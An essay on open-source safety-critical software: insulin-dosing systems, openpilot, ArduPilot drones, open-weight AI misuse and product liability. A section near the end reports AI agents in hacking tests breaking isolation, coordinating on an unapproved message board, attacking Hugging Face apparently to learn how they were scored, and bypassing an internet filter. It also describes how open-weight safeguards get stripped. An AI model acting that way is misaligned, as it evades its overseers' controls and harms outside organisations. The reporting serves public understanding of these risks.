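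The limit is meant to keep any overdose small enough to treat with sugar. In the example, an hour at the maximum rate delivers two extra units of insulin. If the person didn't need them and one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, a glass of orange juice makes up for the excess. But a person can't treat an overdose while asleep, and eight hours at that rate would add 16 units. A second setting therefore limits how much extra insulin can build up. Its default is zero, so a new user's program mostly reduces insulin when glucose is heading too low. It adds insulin to bring down high glucose only after the user has raised the setting.

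The original version of OpenAPS cannot give a bolus. A fault that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal dose, whereas repeating a command for a background rate only makes that rate last a little longer. If information is missing or contradictory, the program returns to the rate that the patient and doctor chose. Comma.ai also treats doing nothing as the safe option, but the argument is more convincing for insulin. Even fast-acting insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak, so the program can often correct a bad decision five minutes later.

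OpenAPS contains no machine learning. Its developers say the basic rules fit on a postcard, and the rules use the same arithmetic that patients already do by hand. Anyone who reads the code can find out why the pump stopped at 3 a.m. Someone reading openpilot's code can check the limits on steering but can't find out why the neural network steered left.

### Why patients published it

The Nightscout project grew out of frustration with device manufacturers, according to O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*. O'Donnell belongs to the patients' movement, #WeAreNotWaiting. Manufacturers had locked glucose readings into their own devices, so a parent at work could not check on a child at school. Patients and their families found a way to send the readings over the internet and published the software.

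In 2013 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner Scott Leibrand let a program control her insulin pump. They later published the code and gave up any ownership rights so that other people could build the same system. O'Donnell and Quigley say a commercial system can take more than eight years and tens of millions of dollars to reach the market.

Publishing the OpenAPS code saved others a lot of work. In *Empowered citizen ‘health hackers’ who are not waiting*, a patient describes forking OpenAPS in 2015 to make a phone app. The dosing calculations already existed, so he could spend his time on the features he wanted. His app couldn't communicate with his pump and only told him what to do, but even that helped him greatly. Other developers adapted the calculations for Android phones and iPhones.

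In September 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system that could both increase and decrease insulin delivery. Lewis had been using hers for almost three years by then, and others had been able to copy it since 2015. Openness explains only part of this lead. Companies and universities already had similar systems in clinical trials. The patients didn't have to wait for approval because each of them built a system for personal use. A company allowed to sell its prototype in 2014 would also have reached patients before 2016.

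The patients' systems have also spread less widely than their early start might suggest. O'Donnell and Quigley put the number of users at over 10,000 in one passage and in the tens of thousands in another, while millions of Americans use glucose sensors and insulin devices. Users have to build the software from its source code and maintain it, although experienced volunteers help them. Anyone can download AndroidAPS, but it has a form of graded release. According to its *Key AAPS features*, beginners work through a series of learning stages, and the app doses automatically only from the seventh.

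### What the trials compared

The strongest evidence that such a system works is the CREATE trial in New Zealand, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned 44 people to use a modified version of AndroidAPS with a glucose sensor and a pump, and 53 to use a sensor and a pump without a program to adjust the dose. About half of the 97 participants were children aged 7 to 15. The researchers measured how much of the time each person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

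Time in this range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the group with the program and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Children and adults benefited about equally. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycaemia, which is glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help. Two people with the program left the trial because of connection problems.

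This is a large benefit, and it is hard to attribute to users' enthusiasm because the researchers chose who got the program. The evidence on safety is weaker because 44 people using the program for 24 weeks adds up to only about 20 years of use. If the program caused one severe event every seven years of use on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 years. The trial also covered only one version of the software on one kind of pump, so its results may not hold for a fork with different dosing rules.

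CREATE compared automatic dosing with no automatic dosing, so it provides little evidence about openness. A closed program might have done just as well against the same control group. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, another open-source system. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but they had chosen Loop themselves, and the study compared them with their own earlier results.

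*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Vancouver, comes closer to comparing open systems with closed ones. It used the records of 143 young people with open-source systems and 55 with a commercial one. After 18 months, glucose was in the target range 62.1% of the time in the open-source group and 61.9% in the commercial group. Longer-term glucose, measured by a blood test, was better in the open-source group at 12 months but not at 18. One person in each group had a severe hypoglycaemic event.

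The paper calls the open systems "non-inferior", but the 18-month figures can't establish that. Only 30 open-source users and 33 commercial users still had sensor data by then, and the confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points worse to 6 points better, where 6 points is almost an hour and a half a day. The patients also weren't randomly assigned, and a clinic had built and supported the open systems, so their users had more help than someone working alone. The study does suggest that patients and volunteers can produce something roughly as good as a company's product.

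### Eating without telling the program

Most dosing systems require the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and take a bolus. OpenAPS users wanted to stop doing this, so its developers relaxed their own strictest rule. A newer version gives very small boluses, as often as every five minutes. Before each one, it sets the background insulin rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe level even if the person stops digesting the meal. It also checks how much insulin is left in the pump, in case another device has just given a dose. Each small bolus is at most a third of what the program estimates the person needs, so even two devices dosing at once would give at most two thirds of that amount.

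Some users then found that they could skip the meal entries. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) tested this with 73 adults in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*. All used an open-source system with meal entries for 12 weeks, and then about half went without entering meals for another 12 weeks. Those who stopped had their glucose in range 66% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, and chance could explain it.

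*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), which Lewis co-authored, stated in January that open-source systems were the only ones people could use without meal entries outside a trial. That lead was already ending, as a commercial system, CamAPS Liberty, received European approval for such use the same month, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*.

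Patients were ahead of the companies twice, first with automatic dosing and then with handling unannounced meals. Nobody has shown that the companies learned either idea from the published code. They may have come to both on their own a little later, since both are obvious goals for anyone working on diabetes. But patients who got the features early benefited in the meantime, which is what most of them wanted.

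### The overdose and the approved version

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices, including home-made dosing systems. It had received a report of one patient who had an insulin overdose and needed medical care. According to 24x7, the patient used an authorised sensor with an unauthorised device that applied its own formula to convert the sensor's signal into glucose values. The values were repeatedly too high, so the dosing system gave too much insulin.

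The dosing program may have worked as its developers intended. OpenAPS is cautious about a single strange reading, but it can't distinguish a long run of false high readings from high glucose. When people combine parts from different sources, somebody has to check the combination, as with openpilot on each car. One reported overdose doesn't establish how common such accidents are, because nobody knows how many people used these systems or how many didn't report mistakes. Medical opinion has since become more favourable. Hejla and colleagues note that the American and European diabetes associations now recommend that doctors support patients who choose open-source dosing.

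By then Tidepool, a non-profit, was already trying to turn Loop into an approved product. Its founder, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that Tidepool took on the project in 2018 because the home-made version had become so popular. His staff brought the volunteers' code into a quality management system, the procedures a device maker uses to control and document changes. Patients supplied evidence by taking part in the study of 558 Loop users. Tidepool applied to the FDA at the end of 2020, according to Stanford Health Care, and received clearance on 23 January 2023.

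Even then nobody could use the app, because it needed a pump that the FDA had authorised to take commands from another organisation's software, and MedTech Dive notes that none existed. In 2024 the FDA cleared twiist, a pump that runs a version of Tidepool's algorithm. Its seller, Sequel, first launched it on a limited basis and later across the United States, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide*.

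About six years therefore passed between the start of Tidepool's project and the clearance of a pump that used its algorithm. That is not much less than O'Donnell and Quigley's eight years for a commercial system, although a pandemic and the search for a pump caused some of the delay. Open code gave Tidepool a working program and hundreds of experienced users, but the evidence, the paperwork and the hardware still took years.

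Tidepool and the FDA agreed in advance on the steps for adding a new pump or sensor, and Tidepool does not have to apply again as long as it follows them. Tidepool also expects other developers to refer to its clearance when they apply for their own. A road regulator could make a similar agreement with comma.ai about supporting more car models, so that a familiar kind of change needs a fixed set of tests instead of a full review.

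### Who took the risk

Most of the people who could have been hurt by an early version of OpenAPS had built it for themselves. They already had diabetes, knew the normal treatment, and accepted the software's risks to avoid others they faced without it. The developers were usually patients or cared for one, so they had a strong reason to find faults. Parents do decide for young children, though, and a driver whose glucose drops too low can hit a cyclist. Even so, a faulty insulin pump endangers few people besides its user, whereas faults in the program that steers a car can endanger everyone on the road.

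Patients could also tell quickly whether a change had helped. A sensor shows how far glucose is from the target 288 times a day, so a patient who changes a setting can compare the two weeks before with the two weeks after. Someone who changes how openpilot brakes can't compare injuries this way because they are too rare. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers injure someone less than once in a million miles. The driver can notice that the ride feels smoother but not that a crash has become more likely. Insulin dosing can also cause rare disasters, and quick feedback doesn't help patients with those.

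Openness seems to speed innovation most when contributors have everything they need to make an improvement and can check it themselves. People with diabetes had the pump, the sensor, the data and a program short enough to understand. Openpilot's contributors have the equivalent of some of these.

### From two cars to 350

In November 2016 openpilot worked on one Honda and one Acura. It now supports more than 350 models from 27 brands. That count is slightly inflated because comma.ai lists some versions of the same car separately, but it is still remarkable for a small company. Volunteers did most of the work of adding cars, since they already had them and could see within minutes whether openpilot turned the wheel.

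The company, which has the driving data, has made most of the progress on the driving model itself. So although the 350 cars are good evidence that openness helped openpilot reach more cars, they are poor evidence that it helped openpilot detect what is on the road.

Supporters of openpilot often cite a ranking that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published in late 2020. Comma.ai's device scored 78 out of 100, ahead of General Motors' Super Cruise with 69 and Tesla's Autopilot with 57. The testers judged how well each system steered and controlled speed, how easy it was to use, how clearly it showed when it was safe to use, how well it kept the driver engaged, and what it did if the driver stopped responding. Comma.ai's device did especially well on keeping the driver engaged, thanks to its camera.

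Beating General Motors and Tesla is impressive for a small company, and the ranking shows that publishing the code didn't prevent good work. But comma.ai wrote the driver monitoring itself and could have sold the same camera with private code. The scores also didn't measure crash rates. Ford's BlueCruise came first in the 2023 ranking, and the following year NHTSA began investigating it after two fatal crashes. Openpilot is now under investigation too.

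### Apollo and Nvidia

Larger companies have also compared their platforms to Android. Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced its self-driving platform Apollo in April 2017 and published the first code that July. Apollo started with about 50 partners, including Ford, Daimler and the parts maker Bosch. But joining a partnership commits a carmaker to very little. Baidu itself became the best-known operator of cars with Apollo technology, through its driverless taxis. Baidu also sells finished systems to carmakers.

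In January 2026 Nvidia released new open models for robots, including one that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into the movements of a humanoid robot. Boston Dynamics, NEURA Robotics and other companies showed machines built with Nvidia technology at the same time. This doesn't reveal how much they rely on the open models, since Nvidia's technology also includes chips and simulation software. The models are free, but a robot maker that adopts them is likely to buy Nvidia's computers to run them. Google similarly gave Android away to protect a business that already made money.

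| Project | What outsiders can use | What the company keeps | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | Driving software and trained model | Most of its driving data | Devices and a subscription |
| Apollo | Driving software | Detailed maps and most of its driving data | Driving systems for carmakers, taxi rides |
| Nvidia's robot models | Trained models, some data and tools | The design of its chips | Chips and computers |
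| Waymo | A dataset for research | Its driving software | Taxi rides |

Each company gives away what helps it sell something else. This can still speed up innovation, because a university laboratory that could never afford to train a robot model can now start with Nvidia's. But the companies hold back the parts that competitors most want, so these platforms provide evidence about a limited kind of openness.

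### The closed driverless taxis

Waymo is the strongest counterexample to Hotz's prediction. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and outsiders have never been able to read or change its driving software. Almost ten years after its release, openpilot still needs a driver to watch the road. Waymo is far ahead in how much of the driving a computer can do without a human.

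Waymo had advantages unrelated to secrecy, though. It began as a Google project in 2009 and has spent billions of dollars. Its cars carry laser scanners and drive in cities it has mapped in detail. Comma.ai was a small start-up, and its device had to work in other companies' cars. Progress per dollar might be a fairer measure, and openpilot could well come out ahead on it. Secrecy also didn't guarantee success. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen supported with billions of dollars, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis two years later.

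Failures matter in judging open release as well. OpenAPS and openpilot are famous because they succeeded, while people seldom write about programs that volunteers published and then abandoned. Comparing only the best-known open and closed projects therefore shows little about what usually happens when a developer publishes its code.

### A fairer test

A better study would follow similar projects before and after some of them open their code. Suppose ten closed projects publish their code and ten others stay closed. The average number of working improvements per project rises from 10 to 16 a year in the first group and from 10 to 14 in the second. Opening the code then accounts for two of the six extra improvements, since the other four would probably have come anyway. The comparison could still mislead if developers tend to open projects that are about to grow quickly, or ones they have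 given up on.

Choosing cars at random would solve that problem. Comma.ai could list 40 cars it plans to support and randomly pick 20 to offer to volunteers. Its own engineers would add the other 20 in private, with a budget equal to the volunteers' rewards. The company could then compare how many months each car took to pass the same safety tests and how many faults drivers found in the following year. It would need to count the faults because either group could finish sooner by testing less.

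Researchers could test whether openness speeds innovation in insulin dosing by giving two randomly chosen groups the same pump, sensor and dosing program, and letting only one group read and change the code. Lal and colleagues describe a study in which 16 adolescents used a locked version of AndroidAPS, so locking the code is technically possible. The trial would have to last long enough for the people with open code to improve it and share what they learned. Researchers would also have to keep those improvements from the locked group, whose members might reasonably object if the open version proved better.

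## Open-weight AI models and deliberate misuse

The patients who published insulin software and the volunteers who added cars to openpilot wanted the programs to work safely, and so did most of the people who copied them. But some people want software so they can harm others. Crash statistics don't help predict what these people will do, because a crash rate depends on all drivers, while deliberate misuse depends on a few people. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. If one download in 100,000 went to someone who wanted to break into computers, that would be 30 such people a month.

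### Hobby software over Russian airfields

ArduPilot is a free autopilot for small drones. It keeps the aircraft stable and flies it along a planned route, and hobbyists and researchers have used it for almost twenty years.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases with 117 small drones, which trucks had carried close to their targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports Ukraine's claim that it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, including bombers. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the attack targeted five airbases and failed at one of them.

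Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, adds that the drones navigated with ArduPilot, which let them continue when their pilots temporarily lost the signal. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, commenting on footage of the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago." The Council on Foreign Relations says only that Ukraine may have used open-source autopilots.

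The developers had tried to keep their software out of wars. Under ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018), members of the development team must not knowingly support weapons that use the software. They also must not change the code for that purpose or test such weapons, even outside the project. Maintainers can reject a contribution or ban the person who made it. ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants, which must never generate code that supports weaponisation.

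A code of conduct binds only people who want to take part in the project, and a weapons maker can download the program without taking part. ArduPilot uses the GPLv3 licence, which lets anyone run and change the software for any purpose. People who distribute a modified version have to share their changes, but an army that modifies the program for its own use can keep its changes secret. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the team admitted that ArduPilot had been used in many conflicts and that the developers could do little except refuse to support or advertise armed drones. In another thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user doubted that moral concerns would trouble the Russians.

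The code of conduct still has some effect. An army gets no help from the people who know the program best, and the public version doesn't fill up with weapons functions. But many functions have both civilian and military uses. One participant in the first thread pointed out that dropping a bag of flour accurately from a drone is the same problem as dropping a bomb. The developers support search and rescue, and a rescue drone may need to drop a life jacket accurately.

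Manufacturers' control over their products hasn't kept drones out of wars either. DJI, a Chinese company that sells consumer drones with closed software, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other sellers.

People also disagree about whether the strike was misuse. It did not violate the licence, its targets were military, and some ArduPilot users think that people defending their country should have such tools. But a group that wants to attack a power station can download the same software. Chatham House warns that non-state groups could copy parts of the operation to attack civilian targets. Ukraine has a large drone industry and could probably have written its own autopilot, so the marginal risk of publishing ArduPilot comes mostly from small groups that could not write their own.

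### Why a steering limit has no counterpart

Openpilot's safety layer can block any steering command above a fixed limit, because such a command is dangerous whoever sends it. No single number separates a general AI model's safe outputs from its dangerous ones. The model produces text, which may be a poem, a medical explanation, a computer program or a series of commands. An **AI agent**, a system that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself, runs such commands immediately.

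The same output can also be good or bad depending on who reads it. A description of a flaw in a web browser helps developers fix it and criminals exploit it, so a filter that blocked every such description would prevent both uses.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies that host a model can also monitor how people use it. But anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model where its developer cannot monitor it.

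The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* finds that open-weight models have benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources, but that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

An agent's operator can put a limit around the agent instead of inside the model, for example by letting it read files but not send anything over the internet. This is the nearest equivalent to the safety layer, since it holds regardless of what the model outputs. But it only restrains agents whose operators choose to use it, and a criminal would leave it out.

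### How far open models trail

If anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, the danger depends largely on what the model can do. The most capable models have so far been closed, and several organisations measure how long open models take to match them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models released since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

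In July Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a little over four months earlier, on 5 February.

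AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no defenders watching it, so a real one would be harder to attack. From both tests, AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

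The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models, has found longer lags in general ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies an overall lag of about six months. Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind on hacking.

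| Who measured it, in 2026 | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

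Part of the spread comes from the choice of model, since Epoch's figure for May follows the best open models while CAISI's is for a single one. The choice of test also matters, because open models seem to be closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with restricted access. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 longer attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, slightly different test.

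AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities. The four-month lag it found may not hold in biology, let alone in driving. The institute also doesn't know whether the lag will last. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and its July results do not show how soon open models will match them.

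The lag may also make open models look less useful to criminals than they are. Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but the public gets the version with the safeguards on. TechInformed makes this point about the tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. As an invented example, suppose a closed model could carry out 50 of 100 attacks, but its safeguards stop nine out of ten, so a criminal could carry out only five. An open model that could carry out only 30 but refuses none would let him carry out six times as many, even though it is months behind.

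It is harder to find out how much people misuse open models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2. This shows interest, but not how many attacks followed. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer leaves no record with its developer, so a low number of reported cases wouldn't be very reassuring.

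### What defenders can do with the time

The lag gives defenders a chance to use a closed model before attackers have an equally good open one. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of those bugs may have been too minor for an attacker to use, but Mozilla had fixed only about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

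A fix protects people only after they install it, however. Suppose the maker of a hospital device gets a new closed model on the day of its release and takes two months to find and repair the flaws in its software. Hospitals then install the update at an even pace over the following year. If an open model catches up after L months, the share of devices with the repair by then is

(L − 2) / 12

With a lag of four months, only 17% of the devices have the fix, and with eight months, half do. Most American phones that still receive updates would be safe in either case, because they typically get a fix within about five weeks. A lag that is long enough for one industry can therefore be much too short for another.

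AI models also make it easier to attack a flaw that a published fix has revealed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Mozilla had not yet sent them to users. The risk from such attacks therefore depends on the delay between publishing a fix and installing it. Anthropic got similar results with its own models, even for closed software, and wants defenders to install fixes faster.

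A developer can also give defenders more time by delaying the release of the weights. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws and delayed the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, says the episode gave credibility to both sides of the debate, because an open developer had shown that it could be careful but had also acknowledged that its model was dangerous enough to need care. Two weeks adds only about a tenth to a four-month window, and the strengthened safeguards didn't last. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests and that Anthropic could get past its safeguards fairly easily.

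### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that the most serious known incidents with AI agents in 2026 involved closed models, which their developers controlled at the time.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. But METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

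On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which Claude models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. AISI has also disclosed an incident of its own, in which agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations.

OpenAI's control over its models was useful after the attack. It had the agents' messages on its own computers, so investigators could work out how many had taken part and what they were trying to do. If an unknown company had been running an open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had only its own records of the break-in. OpenAI could also tighten the controls on all its agents at once. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, and later said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Nobody could have imposed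 such a pause on everyone with a copy of an open model.

But OpenAI had these powers before the attack too, and they didn't prevent it. The messages were useful only once somebody read them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, despite the new controls, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

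These incidents are strong evidence that closed models can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that publishing weights is safe, because developers also have to train and test an open-weight model before releasing it, and its agents could escape during those tests. After the release, thousands of other people can run the model, and many will know less about containing agents than OpenAI does.

The Straits Times reported that Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception and rule-breaking by agents that used Chinese models, many of which are open, but no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped its operator's control. Less capable models may be easier to contain, or fewer people may run them in large groups. Any escapes may also have gone unreported. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made it public, and a small firm might never notice that its agents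 had broken into someone else's server.

None of these agents was following a criminal's instructions, so the incidents are also weak evidence of how well control works against deliberate misuse. An earlier case is more informative. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims, although a few attacks had already succeeded. With an open-weight model, the developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known whom to warn.

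Open models can also help the victims. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack. A company under attack may prefer to run a model on its own computers so that it doesn't have to send confidential records to anyone else or wait for permission to ask about hacking. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He argues that a model equally available to a ransomware gang and a hospital would probably help the gang first, because the gang can change its methods in a week and the hospital can't.

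## Who is responsible when free software causes harm

When a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most people blame the criminal first. It is harder to say who should pay after a road accident, especially if a volunteer who never met the driver wrote some of the vehicle's software.

Suppose a woman in California buys a comma four from comma.ai, which InsideEVs lists at $999. She installs a volunteer's fork by typing its web address into the device, as sunnypilot tells its users to do. The fork's author has replaced comma.ai's driving model with one that detects cyclists two seconds later than the original. Her Honda Civic hits a cyclist while the fork is controlling the car and she is looking at her phone. His medical bills and lost earnings come to $2 million.

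He could try to sue the driver, the fork's author, comma.ai (as the original developer or the seller of the device) and Honda. State law governs most such claims in the United States and varies from state to state.

### The driver

The cyclist's easiest claim is against the driver. He has to prove that she was negligent, meaning that she failed to take reasonable care and so injured him. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, it wrote that the driver of a car with a Level 2 system "remains fully responsible at all times".

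But she may be unable to pay. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for injuries to one person. If she has the minimum and few savings, the cyclist's lawyer will look for someone with more money.

A driver's negligence doesn't clear everyone else of responsibility. In August 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* held a driver 67% responsible for a crash and Tesla 33%. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for his dropped phone when the car hit two people beside a parked car, killing one. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The case is of limited use for judging liability for free code, because Tesla sold the car and controlled its software, but it shows that a company can't count on the driver's duty to supervise as a complete defence.

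If a jury split the cyclist's $2 million in the same way, a company's share would be $660,000. But California lets an injured person collect the full amount of losses such as medical bills and lost earnings from any of those responsible. If the driver had no money, the company might have to pay nearly all of it.

### The author and the disclaimer

The fork's author published it under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. The disclaimer is most effective against claims by users. If the crash had only dented the Civic and the driver had sued for a $3,000 repair because the fork failed to brake, the author could have answered that the software came with no warranty. Heather Meeker, a software lawyer, called open source a "buyer beware" model in IEEE Spectrum's *Who’s Liable for George Hotz’s Self-Driving Software?*. She also said that nobody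 can contract out of product liability for personal injury, so the disclaimer would protect the author less if the driver had been hurt and a court considered the fork a product.

The disclaimer doesn't bind the cyclist, because he never accepted the licence. Michael Overly, another lawyer whom IEEE Spectrum interviewed, said that an injured stranger could sue for negligence from anywhere in the world. He advised adding a term that makes users pay any damages the developer owes because of them. Openpilot's terms now include one. It doesn't limit the cyclist's claim, and only lets comma.ai try to recover its money from the driver. If comma.ai had to pay $2 million and the driver had $50,000, it could recover at most $50,000 from her.

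To win against the fork's author, the cyclist would have to prove that the author owed other road users reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the crash. Open code would help him, because an expert could replay the crash on both the fork and the official version to see whether the author's change caused it. Comma.ai's published rules for forks could also serve as evidence of what a careful developer does. An author who had weakened driver monitoring would have a much weaker defense than one who had kept it and run every test.

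A warning can help a developer even where the disclaimer doesn't apply. Lawrence Rosen, a specialist in open-source law, thought Hotz could be at risk if he encouraged unsafe use or failed to warn people. Openpilot's warning in capitals is some evidence that comma.ai warned its users, though a court might doubt that a warning to drivers is enough to protect cyclists.

Hotz told IEEE Spectrum that the code wasn't his and that comma.ai had released it. That matters because a company's owners normally risk only what they have invested in it. A volunteer who publishes a fork usually has no company and no insurance for such claims. The volunteer therefore has more to lose than Hotz did, and the cyclist would probably collect less in damages.

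### The seller and the carmaker

In most states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the business was careful. This is called **strict liability**. California's supreme court extended it to bystanders in 1969, reasoning that they need at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product.

A volunteer who gives away a fork isn't ordinarily in the business of selling it. But Meeker warned that charging nothing may not be a defence, since someone who hands out free lightbulbs that explode could be liable. A lightbulb is clearly a product, but the lawyers did not agree on whether code is one. Rosen said openpilot was not, while Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, said he didn't know.

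An older case supports both answers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that charts for pilots are products, since they are tools like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. The driver used the fork's code as a tool, like the charts, though a programmer who reads the code uses it like the book.

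The comma four itself is certainly a product. Comma.ai's *Supported Cars* page lists 332 cars, with the parts each one needs and a link to buy them. The company promises there that a supported car "just works" and claims that all of them offer "a better experience than any stock system". The cyclist's lawyer would probably quote these claims to the jury.

Comma.ai would reply that the device was sound when sold and that the driver then changed the software. Sellers often win with this defence, but it is weaker when they could foresee the change, and comma.ai's setup screen lets users enter the address of other software. The cyclist could argue that a device which accepts any driving model without testing it is badly designed. Comma.ai could point to its safety layer, which the fork had not changed. A court could reasonably side with either.

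Honda has the strongest argument that it is not responsible. Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, subject to checks by NHTSA, and Honda neither installed nor approved the device.

| Whom the cyclist sues | What he would have to show | His main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | She wasn't watching the road | She may have too little money or insurance |
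| The fork's author | A careless change caused the crash | The author may be anonymous or unable to pay |
| Comma.ai, as developer | Its own code was at fault | The fork had replaced the driving model |
| Comma.ai, as seller | The device's design was defective | The driver had changed the software |
| Honda | The Civic had a defect, such as faulty emergency braking | Honda had nothing to do with the device |

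### Hotz's argument against the regulator

A lawsuit may compensate the cyclist, but NHTSA is responsible for preventing further crashes. Hotz argued in 2016 that the agency regulates products that companies sell and has no power over free code, because free code is more like speech.

Giving a component away doesn't necessarily exempt it from the federal Safety Act, which defines motor vehicle equipment to include components "manufactured or sold" as an addition to a vehicle. Hotz could answer that text on a website is not a component. But in September 2016, two months before he released openpilot, NHTSA had issued guidance that treated software, including aftermarket software, as motor vehicle equipment.

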